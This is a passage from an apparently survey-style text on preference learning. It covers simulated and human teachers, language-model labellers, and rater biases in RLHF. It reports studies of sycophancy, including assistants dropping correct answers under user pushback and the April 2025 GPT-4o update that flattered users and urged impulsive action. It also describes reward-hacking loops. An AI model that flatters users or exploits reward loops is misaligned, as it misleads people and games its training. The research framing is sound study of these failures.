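The myopic teacher did little harm here, but this is weak evidence about systematic bias in general. Walking is repetitive, so the end of a clip looks much like the rest of it. The bias also did more harm when labels were scarcer. With 1,000 labels on Quadruped, PEBBLE scored 0.73 with the myopic teacher and 0.86 with the perfect one.

Two attempts to limit the damage had mixed results. Lee and colleagues trained the reward model towards 95% confidence in each label instead of 100%, and saw only marginal gains with the mistake teacher on Walker. The 2024 paper's method, REED, also trains part of the reward model to predict what happens next, using all of the agent's experience, labelled or not. On Quadruped with 2,000 labels, one version raised the score from 0.56 to 1.0 with the stochastic teacher, but only from 0.55 to 0.70 with the mistake teacher.

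### Choosing questions for a teacher who makes mistakes

A program's choice of questions affects how many wrong answers it gets. If it asks mostly about pairs with similar reward, the stochastic teacher's error rate rises towards 50%, while the mistake teacher's stays at 10%.

Close pairs can still be the best ones to ask about. For a teacher who follows the Bradley-Terry model and whose labels are then flipped at rate $\varepsilon$, the information that one label carries about the reward gap (its Fisher information) is

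$$I = \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\, p^2 (1-p)^2}{q(1-q)}$$

where $p$ is the chance of choosing $A$ before any flip and $q$ is the chance after it. Without flips this reduces to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.007 for a pair with a gap of 5. How often a teacher wavers shows how close two options are, whereas the answer to an easy question is known in advance. A flip rate of 10% lowers the even pair's value by about a third, to 0.16, and the clear pair's by more than 95%. Random mistakes therefore strengthen the case for close pairs, provided that the reward model can tell which pairs are close.

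B-Pref's results on Quadruped agree with this. B-Pref compared random selection with picking the pairs on which the reward models were least certain, picking pairs that covered varied behaviour, and combining the two. The uncertainty-based methods did best, while coverage was no better than random selection and took longer. With the equal teacher, the uncertain pairs produced more ties but still led to higher returns.

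Choosing the most uncertain pairs may not help much. In *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from teachers with conflicting preferences, picking them from a pool ten times larger gave a modest gain over uniform sampling, and how much behaviour each query covered mattered more. Christiano and colleagues had suggested choosing queries by the expected value of their information, which would have to include the chance of a wrong answer.

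Real people may also make more mistakes when a question is hard, which neither $\beta$ nor $\varepsilon$ alone describes well. Some methods therefore favour questions that people find easy. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that this involves a trade-off, because decisions near the point of indifference are probably the hardest to make but are also needed to identify a person's preferences exactly.

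### Language models as stand-in teachers

A scripted teacher needs a reward formula, which a new task lacks, so some researchers have asked language models to judge the behaviour. *PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gave several copies of GPT-4o a description of the task and an outline of the simulator's code. Each copy wrote a Python function that scores a whole segment, and these functions then labelled the pairs of segments. The functions differed in what they measured, such as smoothness or energy use, and in how they weighted each criterion.

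PrefCLM combines the scores with Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for merging uncertain evidence. It turns each function's two scores into shares that add up to one, $s_A$ and $s_B$. It assigns a belief of $0.3 \times (1 - |s_A - s_B|)$ to "can't tell" and divides the rest between A and B in proportion to their shares. It then multiplies the beliefs of different functions, drops the contradictory combinations, and rescales what remains.

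Suppose one function scores the segments 6 and 4, and another scores them 3 and 7. Their beliefs in $A$, $B$ and "can't tell" are 46%, 30% and 24% for the first function, and 25%, 57% and 18% for the second. Combining these gives 38%, 55% and 7%, so the label goes to $B$, whereas a majority vote would have been tied. However, the method depends on arbitrary features of the code. Adding 100 to all of a function's scores would leave its rankings unchanged but make every comparison look undecided.

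Wang's team tested PrefCLM with PEBBLE on six tasks, with five runs each. With ten functions, PrefCLM did about as well as scripted teachers on most tasks and better on two robot-arm tasks, but not better at locomotion. On a running task, the robot trained with PrefCLM used both legs, while the one trained with the scripted teacher hopped on its back leg. The benchmark's true reward formula didn't rule out hopping, so agreement with it is an imperfect measure of label quality.

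On Walker, the average final return rose from 479 with one function to 719 with three and 847 with ten, but twenty did no better (845). Majority voting with ten functions reached 760. Replacing one of three GPT-4o models with the weaker GPT-3.5 made almost no difference (715), but three copies of GPT-3.5 reached only 582. In a test with a feeding robot, ten people commented on its movements between rounds of training. They rated the resulting behaviour higher than that of a version that relied on a single language model.

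Such teachers make systematic errors, unlike B-Pref's random flips. A scoring function gives the same wrong answer each time it is applied to the same pair, and functions written by the same model can share a flaw that voting among them does not correct. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes a case in which open models with up to 32 billion parameters did badly at comparing paths through a grid, mainly because they miscounted how often each path reached the goal. GPT-4.1, which could write and run code to do the counting, labelled all 100 test pairs correctly.

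A model's errors also depend on its input. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to PrefCLM, reports that language models given lists of positions and actions tend to invent events, especially where fine spatial detail matters, while vision-language models given images of the robot often miss the timing of a movement. PRIMT queries both kinds of model several times, with the two segments in random order. When the models disagree, it gives more weight to the vision model if the segments look very different. Measured against a perfect scripted teacher, this produced more correct labels than a method that used images alone. Giving one model both the images and the lists worked poorly.

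Better prompts can't supply information that is missing from an image. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that images from one fixed position may make it impossible to match the true labels. Its method can tolerate this, and the agent learned even when every label was wrong, because it also received a true reward for completing the task, which an agent trained only on labels would not get.

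Other systems use a model only for routine labelling. *Preference VLM* (2025) sends labels that look unreliable to a person, and *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) passes uncertain pairs from a small model to a more reliable source. This saves human effort, but a pair that the model labels wrongly with full confidence may never reach the person who could correct it.

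## How people who train agents differ from simulated teachers

Each of B-Pref's simulated teachers judges a clip by adding up the rewards that a fixed formula gives its steps. People who train agents often also respond to other things, such as whether the agent is improving or where it is heading. This is clearest with evaluative feedback, where the teacher reacts to one action at a time.

### The same step can earn praise or blame

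MacGlashan and colleagues designed their dog-training experiment so that everyone rated the same step and only the dog's past differed. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told them that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green tiles, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted path. Participants rated each step with a slider marked from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

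The dog made three trips. On the first two it behaved as the researchers had described, and on the third it always took the alright route. The first step of the third trip drew these ratings, on a scale from −50 to 50:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Ratings varied widely within each group, but those for the bad dogs differed significantly from those for the alright and good dogs (p < 0.01 for both). The alright and good groups didn't differ significantly from each other. Participants had been told in advance how good their dog was, so some may have reacted to the description rather than to what they saw, but in either case the rating depended on more than the step itself.

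The paper's algorithm, COACH, assumes that people rate an action by its advantage,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total future reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total if the policy also chooses the action in $s$. The same detour therefore has a positive advantage for a bad dog and a negative one for a good dog.

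This could also explain why trainers give less feedback as training goes on, which several earlier studies had observed. Once an agent nearly always picks the right action, that action is barely better than the agent's usual behaviour, so its advantage is close to zero. MacGlashan's team point out that tired trainers would produce the same pattern.

The advantage doesn't fit the ratings exactly, though. The dog's usual step has an advantage of zero, yet participants who had already watched the dog take the alright route twice rated the step −18.3. They may have been punishing the lack of progress, or comparing the dog with the shortest path the task asked for.

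### Why such feedback fails as a fixed reward

Suppose a teacher gives +1 for each step towards a door and −0.5 for each step away from it. The teacher means each +1 as encouragement to keep going, but an agent that maximizes its total reward treats it as points to collect. The agent can earn 0.5 per round trip by stepping forwards and backwards. If it does this for long enough, it earns more than the few points available for reaching the door. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle.

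When teachers taper off their feedback and the program records their silence as zero reward, an action the agent has mastered appears to have lost its value.

TAMER, which predicts the teacher's reactions, avoids the cycles because it considers only the next reaction. But it still assumes that the reaction to a given action stays the same over time. MacGlashan's team used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to show how this assumption can cause mistakes. They first trained it to stay still in front of a ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large score, and then to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they put both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

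The single reward was lower than TAMER had predicted for staying, so TAMER lowered that prediction. Suppose the predictions were 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward. A rating of 1 lowers the first prediction, and once it drops below 3, the robot moves forward.

COACH instead applies each piece of feedback $f$ directly to the policy's parameters $\theta$, with a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

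Any praise for an action makes the agent more likely to repeat it, even if the praise is weaker than before. Silence changes nothing, so a teacher can stop giving feedback on a behavior the agent has learned without the agent unlearning it.

Human feedback also has to be corrected for delay, unlike a simulated teacher's. People react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. The TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had made 6 to 24 more choices by then. COACH therefore applied each reaction to the action from six steps earlier and, with gradually decreasing weight, to the actions before it.

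With these adjustments, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but tended to forget earlier lessons, and it failed on the two that combined simpler ones. One of the researchers did all the training and deliberately used strategies that suit COACH, so the comparison is weak evidence of how either method would perform with an ordinary user.

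### Feedback as a message to the learner

Ho and colleagues argued in 2019 that people use rewards and punishments as communication rather than as reinforcement. According to *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), people in that work failed to teach simple reinforcement learners to follow a path through a grid of nine tiles, because the learners often found cycles of actions that earned positive reward. People found it much easier to teach a learner that treated each reaction as a hint about which action was right.

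Chuang's team wanted to know what kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. They used another virtual dog, this time on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The dog started on the tile next to the door, and the participant had to teach it to walk right from every tile. This is hard because a dog that goes straight to the door never visits the other tiles. The teacher has to discourage it from walking right until it has reached the far left, and then teach it to walk right. An ideal teacher needs 11 steps on average.

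The dogs were mostly Q-learners, which keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how good each action is on each tile. After feedback $r$, the dog updates its estimate for the action it took:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the latest experience overrides earlier ones, and $\gamma$ sets how much the value of the next tile $s'$ counts. The researchers fixed $\alpha$ at 0.9 and varied $\gamma$. They also included two learners of the kind Ho's team had favoured, which add up or average the feedback for each action. Each of the 791 people they recruited trained three dogs of one type, with at most 40 steps per dog.

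When the screen previewed the effect of each rating, participants successfully trained 51% of the dogs with $\gamma = 0$, but only 37% of those with $\gamma = 0.45$ and 22% of those with $\gamma = 0.9$. The success rate was about 30% for learners that added up or averaged the feedback. Successful training took 21 steps or more on average, nearly twice the ideal number. Hiding the preview made training slightly slower but had no significant effect on the success rate.

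At $\gamma = 0$, nine-tenths of the dog's new estimate comes from the latest rating, so a single scolding can undo earlier praise. At $\gamma = 0.9$, feedback can have the opposite of its intended effect. If the dog values the next tile at 2, a scolding of −1 for stepping onto it gives $-1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 0.8$, and the dog treats the step as good. Chuang and colleagues conclude that people expect a learner to be predictable and to respond to the feedback of the moment.

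They also proved that an ideal teacher could train all of their Q-learners equally fast, so they attributed the differences to people's assumptions. But the proof allows feedback of any size, and the participants' slider only ran from −1 to 1. This limit probably explains part of the gap, especially for the learners that add up or average all past feedback, because they need several new ratings to outweigh several old ones.

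The researchers then tested whether the order of the feedback mattered. For each participant, they shuffled the ratings given to the same action on the same tile and trained 1,000 simulated dogs on the shuffled feedback. None of the dogs learned the task. A simulated teacher that added random errors to a participant's average rating for each action would lose the same information, because its feedback wouldn't change as the lesson progressed.

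### What people weigh when they compare clips

Comparisons avoid part of this problem, since a standard that rises with the agent's ability applies to both clips and largely cancels out. But the usual Bradley-Terry model still assumes that the teacher gives each step a reward of its own and adds these up with equal weight. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, argue that neither part of this is realistic. Someone watching a video judges later events in the light of earlier ones, and a striking moment can outweigh everything else. Their model keeps the logistic form and replaces the plain sum with

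$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\, r_t$$

where the reward $r_t$ can depend on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. A transformer, the kind of network that language models use, computes both:

1. It reads the states and actions in order and produces a summary of the clip so far at each step.
2. A final layer turns each summary into a reward and two vectors, a "query" and a "key".
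3. The layer compares each step's query with the keys of all the steps, and converts the matches into shares that add up to one. The weight $w_t$ is the average share that step $t$ receives.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 on nine steps and −5 on a tenth, when it falls over. With equal weights, its average is 0.4, higher than that of a slow, steady robot that earns 0.3 on every step. If the fall gets a weight of 0.4 and the other nine steps share the remaining 0.6, the first robot's average drops to −1.4, below the steady robot's 0.3.

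The network learns its weights from ordinary preference labels, without anyone marking the important moments. In clips of a four-legged robot in a maze, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. The network's memory of earlier steps also helped Kim's team teach a one-legged robot to do two backflips in a single jump, using 300 human comparisons. A reward model that received only the current state and action failed at this task because it could not track how many rotations the robot had completed.

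Another proposal is that people judge decisions as well as outcomes. For example, in a task where every step gives a reward of −1, two clips might each show a robot starting five steps from the goal. The robot takes two steps towards the goal in the first clip and two steps away in the second. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each one half the time, although nearly everyone would prefer the first.

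Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, replace the sum of rewards with regret, meaning how far the robot's choices fell short of the best possible ones. Each action's score is its optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, where the stars mean that the agent behaves optimally from then on. The best action scores zero and any other action scores less. COACH makes a similar comparison, but with the agent's current behaviour as the standard. If each action has a predictable result and later rewards count in full, the sum over a clip simplifies to

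$$\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t) = \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

In the example, the value of a state is the negative of its distance from the goal. The first robot scores $-2 - 3 + 5 = 0$ and the second scores $-2 - 7 + 5 = -4$, so the model predicts that about 98% of choices will favour the first. The two models agree when both clips start in the same state and run until the task ends, because the value terms then cancel.

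Knox's team found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did and led to better learned rewards. They worked with simple grid worlds and left larger neural networks to future research. Regret is also harder to use, because the program needs the optimal values, which change whenever its reward estimate changes. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the older summed-reward model remains appealing because it makes learning a reward simpler and so much research already builds on it.

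*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people choose by regret but the learning algorithm assumes they choose by summed reward. The reward model then learns approximately the optimal advantage. If the model learned the advantage perfectly, the agent would still act correctly, because the best action would have the highest score in every state. But good actions would all score about zero, so a small error could push the score of a harmless loop slightly above zero, and the agent would gain reward by repeating it.

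### Training agents on real labels

Human labels have worked about as well as simulated ones in some tasks and much worse in others. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on 700 human comparisons per task, and compared them with robots trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons from a perfect simulated teacher. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the simulated ones to equally efficient, but on Ant, a four-legged robot, they were clearly better. People had been told to prefer an upright robot, which guided learning better than the small bonus for staying upright in the benchmark's formula.

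The team also asked contractors to play several Atari games for five minutes each, then collected 5,500 human comparisons per game. On most games, agents trained on these labels did as well as agents trained on simulated ones or slightly worse, and often matched agents trained on 40% fewer simulated labels. On the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score. On Q*bert, agents trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

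Christiano's team suggest that human labels performed worse than simulated ones because contractors made mistakes, labelled inconsistently with one another, and worked at an uneven pace. When someone labels in bursts, a large share of the labels covers one narrow stage of training. The hopping robot progressed irregularly because one contractor departed from the schedule, a problem that B-Pref's simulated teachers never cause. These comparisons are rough because each human result comes from a single run, while the simulated results are averages of three or five runs, and because one of the researchers labelled two of the robot tasks.

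Kim and colleagues repeated each experiment eight times with different random seeds. Their agents learned from recordings of earlier behaviour, with rewards fitted either to human labels or to those of a perfect simulated teacher. For the mazes and locomotion, a score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert, and for the robot arm the score is the percentage of successful attempts. Each cell gives the average with simulated labels, then with human ones:

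| Reward model | Mazes | Locomotion | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26 / 20 | 80 / 62 | 77 / 73 |
| With memory, equal weights | 39 / 24 | 86 / 71 | 73 / 69 |
| Preference Transformer | 50 / 49 | 80 / 84 | 78 / 75 |

Agents trained on the true reward scored 59, 84 and 79. Human labels lowered the averages of the two simpler models everywhere, while Preference Transformer lost little or gained. On locomotion, the model with memory and equal weights scored best with simulated labels but did worse than Preference Transformer with human labels. Kim's team conclude that evaluation with simulated teachers can be misleading.

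The results behind these averages vary widely. The standard model's drop on locomotion comes entirely from the hopping robot, and mostly from one dataset, where its score fell from 63 to 12 with a standard deviation of 30 between runs. On the two-legged walker, it did about equally well with both kinds of label. The maze results may also be unreliable. An, Zuo and colleagues (2023) left this benchmark out of their tests in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* after finding a crucial bug in its code.

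The researchers in Kim's experiments also labelled the data themselves, judging between 100 and 1,000 pairs per dataset, usually in ten minutes or less. They expected crowdworkers' labels to be noisy, so they left tests with crowdworkers to later work. An's team reused these labels for the hopper and the walker. Two papers that report results with real human preferences can therefore depend on the same few hundred judgements by the same few experts.

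*RIME*, whose method filters out suspicious labels, includes a test with five students from unrelated fields who knew nothing about robotics. The researchers told them only that the aim was to make a one-legged robot do backflips. The agent received 100 labels in batches of ten. Nearly 40% of the students' labels disagreed with a reward formula that experts had written for the backflip. With RIME, the robot still learned to do consecutive backflips, and it did much better than with PEBBLE on the same students' labels.

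### When a person and the formula disagree

If the errors were random, 100 labels with a 40% flip rate would be worth about four error-free ones on close pairs, by the earlier calculation. RIME's performance in simulation dropped sharply at a flip rate of just 30%, even with 500 or more labels. A robot seems unlikely to learn a backflip from so little information, so the students' labels were probably much more useful than the error rate suggests. The students may have disagreed with the formula mainly on pairs that it scored almost equally, or cared about a different aspect of the jump.

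Kim's team compared their own labels with the simulated teacher's and found that the two disagreed quite often on every task. In one pair of maze clips, the simulated teacher preferred the robot that was closer to the goal but lying on its back, while the person preferred the one still on its feet. The person's answer is more useful for training, but it would count as a mistake in an error rate calculated from the benchmark's formula.

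The instructions contributed to these disagreements. Kim's team had agreed to mark down a robot that was falling, or a walker that used only one leg, however far it went. The benchmark's formula for locomotion rewards speed and survival and penalizes forceful actions. Viewers can't directly see how hard a motor is working, so even a careful person will sometimes "wrongly" choose a clip that scores lower because of this penalty. Christiano's team had removed such penalties from their robot tasks for this reason. Kim's instructions kept saving energy as a goal, though people could only guess energy use from the movement.

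An's team plotted the reward that a model had learned from preferences on the hopping robot against the benchmark's true reward, and found that the learned reward failed to capture the underlying structure. They suspect that people attend to some parts of a clip and ignore others. Their method skips the reward model and moves the policy towards the actions in preferred clips. On tasks with many joints to control, agents trained this way on human labels outperformed agents that other methods had trained on the true reward. So a poor match between the learned reward and the benchmark's doesn't necessarily mean that the labels are bad for training.

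Results obtained with a perfect simulated teacher can still be a reasonable first estimate for short tasks with clear instructions. In Kim's robot-arm tasks, switching from simulated to human labels lowered each model's average score by no more than five points, and in Christiano's robot tasks, human labels were at worst half as efficient as simulated ones. Using random label flips to represent human error has less support. *RIME* acknowledges that real people's errors may differ from those simulated in B-Pref, and that researchers need more realistic simulated errors.

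To build better simulations, researchers would need to distinguish people's mistakes from their disagreements with the benchmark's reward formula. Showing people the same pair of clips twice, some time apart, would estimate how inconsistent they are without using the formula. Showing the clips from a second angle or at half speed would reveal some of the errors they make consistently. If someone still disagrees with the formula after a better look, the formula may need correcting.

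## Systematic biases in people's ratings of language-model answers

Researchers have no benchmark formula to compare with people's ratings of chatbot answers. To detect a bias, they either change one feature of an answer and see whether the ratings change, or record many features and estimate how much each affects people's choices.

### Confident tone and length

Raters often miss factual errors, and they miss more when an answer sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to give each of 900 answers an overall score from 1 to 5. A second group checked the answers for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of text the user had supplied lowered it much less.

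The researchers then used hidden instructions to make the models sound authoritative or unsure. They collected new ratings and checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers. By the researchers' count, cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, but crowdworkers thought they contained more. The researchers had designed the experiment, so their count isn't a fully neutral standard.

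Asking people to rate accuracy separately doesn't stop an answer's other flaws from affecting the rating. Hosking's team showed crowdworkers some answers a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, even though the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the prompt. The team suspect that a bad first impression affects every later judgement.

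Because raters prefer confident answers, training on their ratings may make the policy sound more confident. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got the same quality scores. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, and the models also differed in size and training data.

It is harder to tell whether a preference for length is a bias, because a longer answer may be better. It can include more useful detail, but also more mistakes. The cautious answers in Hosking's experiment tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. A reward model that favours long answers doesn't prove that raters do, since *Aligning to Illusions* found the same preference after training on random labels. A cleaner test would be to pad answers without adding information and see whether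 ratings rise. Even a small bonus for length, whatever its source, can make a policy write long answers most of the time, as the earlier calculation showed.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. If the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer at the start, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on poems and arguments that the user claimed to like. These models are long out of date, but the researchers also asked whether human labels had taught them this behaviour, and that question is still open.

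To investigate it, Sharma's team took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, the dataset of chatbot comparisons. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. The team then fitted the model

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is $+1$ if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, $-1$ if $B$ has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters to people's choices when the other features stay the same. This simple model predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

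Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

Raters who don't know the subject also have to rely on how convincing an answer sounds. Sharma and colleagues compared correct answers with well-written ones that confirmed a user's mistaken belief. People and reward models tended to prefer the correct answers, but sometimes chose the others.

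The team also tested the effect of optimizing answers against the reward model behind Claude 2. Stronger optimization increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. They then gave the same reward model a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. Choosing the highest-scoring of several generated answers yielded more truthful answers with this version than with the original. So the reward model could identify truthful answers better than its ordinary scores suggested.

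People who use sycophantic models may not notice the sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises studies in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted sycophantic models more, considered them less biased, and were more willing to use them again.

Agreeing with a user is a fault only if the user is wrong. So Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. The model's judgment of whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test items.

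They applied this to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website vote between answers from different models. Community Alignment contains choices among four answers by annotators in five countries. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points:

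| Dataset | Pairs that were equally agreeable | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 39.6% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 69.8% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is justified because the user was right. The labels therefore don't support the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally like flattery. Chatbot Arena is a worrying exception on moral questions, where voters favoured agreement most when the claim was invalid. The preference there also rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high, whereas in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

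Even a weak overall preference for sycophantic answers can increase sycophancy on particular prompts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* used factual questions in which the user states or defends a wrong answer. For each question, the researchers generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers endorsing the mistake scored higher on average. Choosing the best-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on these prompts and less common on the others.

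The paper's analysis also explains why how often agreeing answers win comparisons is an unreliable guide to their reward. Under Bradley-Terry, the average reward gap depends on the average log-odds of winning, which gives lopsided contests extra weight. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine correcting answers 40% of the time, but beats a tenth, badly written one 99% of the time. It wins 46% of comparisons overall, yet its reward is about 0.09 higher than the correcting answers' average.

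The same researchers suggest that some raters favour an answer because they share the user's mistake. If so, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, as Chatbot Arena's visitors do. The high figure for invalid moral claims fits this idea, but the three datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions.

Some sycophancy comes from sources other than human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on scores from language-model judges. Scores from judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than scores from judges whose instructions suppressed those values. Across 14 models, placing a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, without any further training.

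### What a reward model learns from the labels

In 2026, *Alignment Tampering* showed that training can amplify a bias when biased answers also happen to be better written. Labels record which answer the rater preferred but not why, so the reward model learns to reward whatever the preferred answers have in common, which can include the bias.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, developed ways to measure what it picks up. They compared two versions of an open reward model with 435 million parameters, one from before training on HH-RLHF and one from after. GPT-4-turbo noted which of 19 features each text had. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the intended targets. The researchers called the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, "spoiler" features, and estimated the effect of every feature on the reward:

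$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \text{error}$$

Here $t(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for whatever the two texts in pair $i$ share, such as the prompt. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, which the paper calls the feature's imprint, is the number of reward points the feature adds when the other features stay the same.

Training on HH-RLHF raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the imprint of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81, so these labels weakened a preference for eloquence that the reward model already had. Someone who examined only the finished model might have attributed the remaining preference to HH-RLHF's raters.

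Revel's team also counted how often the reward model's ranking of two answers contradicted the human label, which they call alignment resistance. This happened on 26% of pairs after training, down from 43% before. On 8% of pairs, the model's ranking matched the human label before training but contradicted it afterwards.

Some of these disagreements may be the raters' mistakes. When GPT-4-turbo preferred one answer, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of those that it ranked wrongly both times. A bias shared by the two models could also explain this gap. GPT-4-turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness on 73% of all pairs, so many of the human labels probably record close or arbitrary choices.

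In a final test, another language model reworded 1% of the pairs while trying to preserve their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features the team tracked, only positive sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by 12% when the rejected answer became more positive and by 13% when the preferred answer became less positive. These effects are small and come from one small reward model, and the feature labels sometimes changed when a different language model assigned them.

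### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The data seemed useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

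Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it had much the same bias as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision, and said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user ratings are good.

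The episode shows that biased ratings from ordinary users can get through a large company's checks, but not how much damage the ratings did by themselves. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not publish results for a version without the thumbs-up reward. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment.

### Who does the rating

Casper and colleagues warned in 2023 that the choice of raters can introduce bias. They cited evidence that ChatGPT models had become more politically biased after RLHF. The cause was unclear, but they noted that OpenAI had selected annotators partly for agreement with its researchers' judgements. Contractors selected this way probably agree with each other more often than members of the public would, so the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors is not a good estimate of how often people in general agree.

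Casper's team called the instructions given to annotators another arbitrary choice, with no public research at the time on how their wording affects labels. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they may disagree even when both apply their definitions carefully.

More recent comparisons suggest that these choices matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think Chatbot Arena's visitors may choose the answer they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may pay more attention to values. They suggest more representative groups of raters might better capture people's objections to undeserved agreement. However, Community Alignment also used different prompts and had annotators choose among four answers, so the low preference for agreement in its data may not be due to who the annotators were. To test this properly,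 researchers would need to give different groups of people the same pairs of answers and the same instructions.

### When there may be no preference to measure

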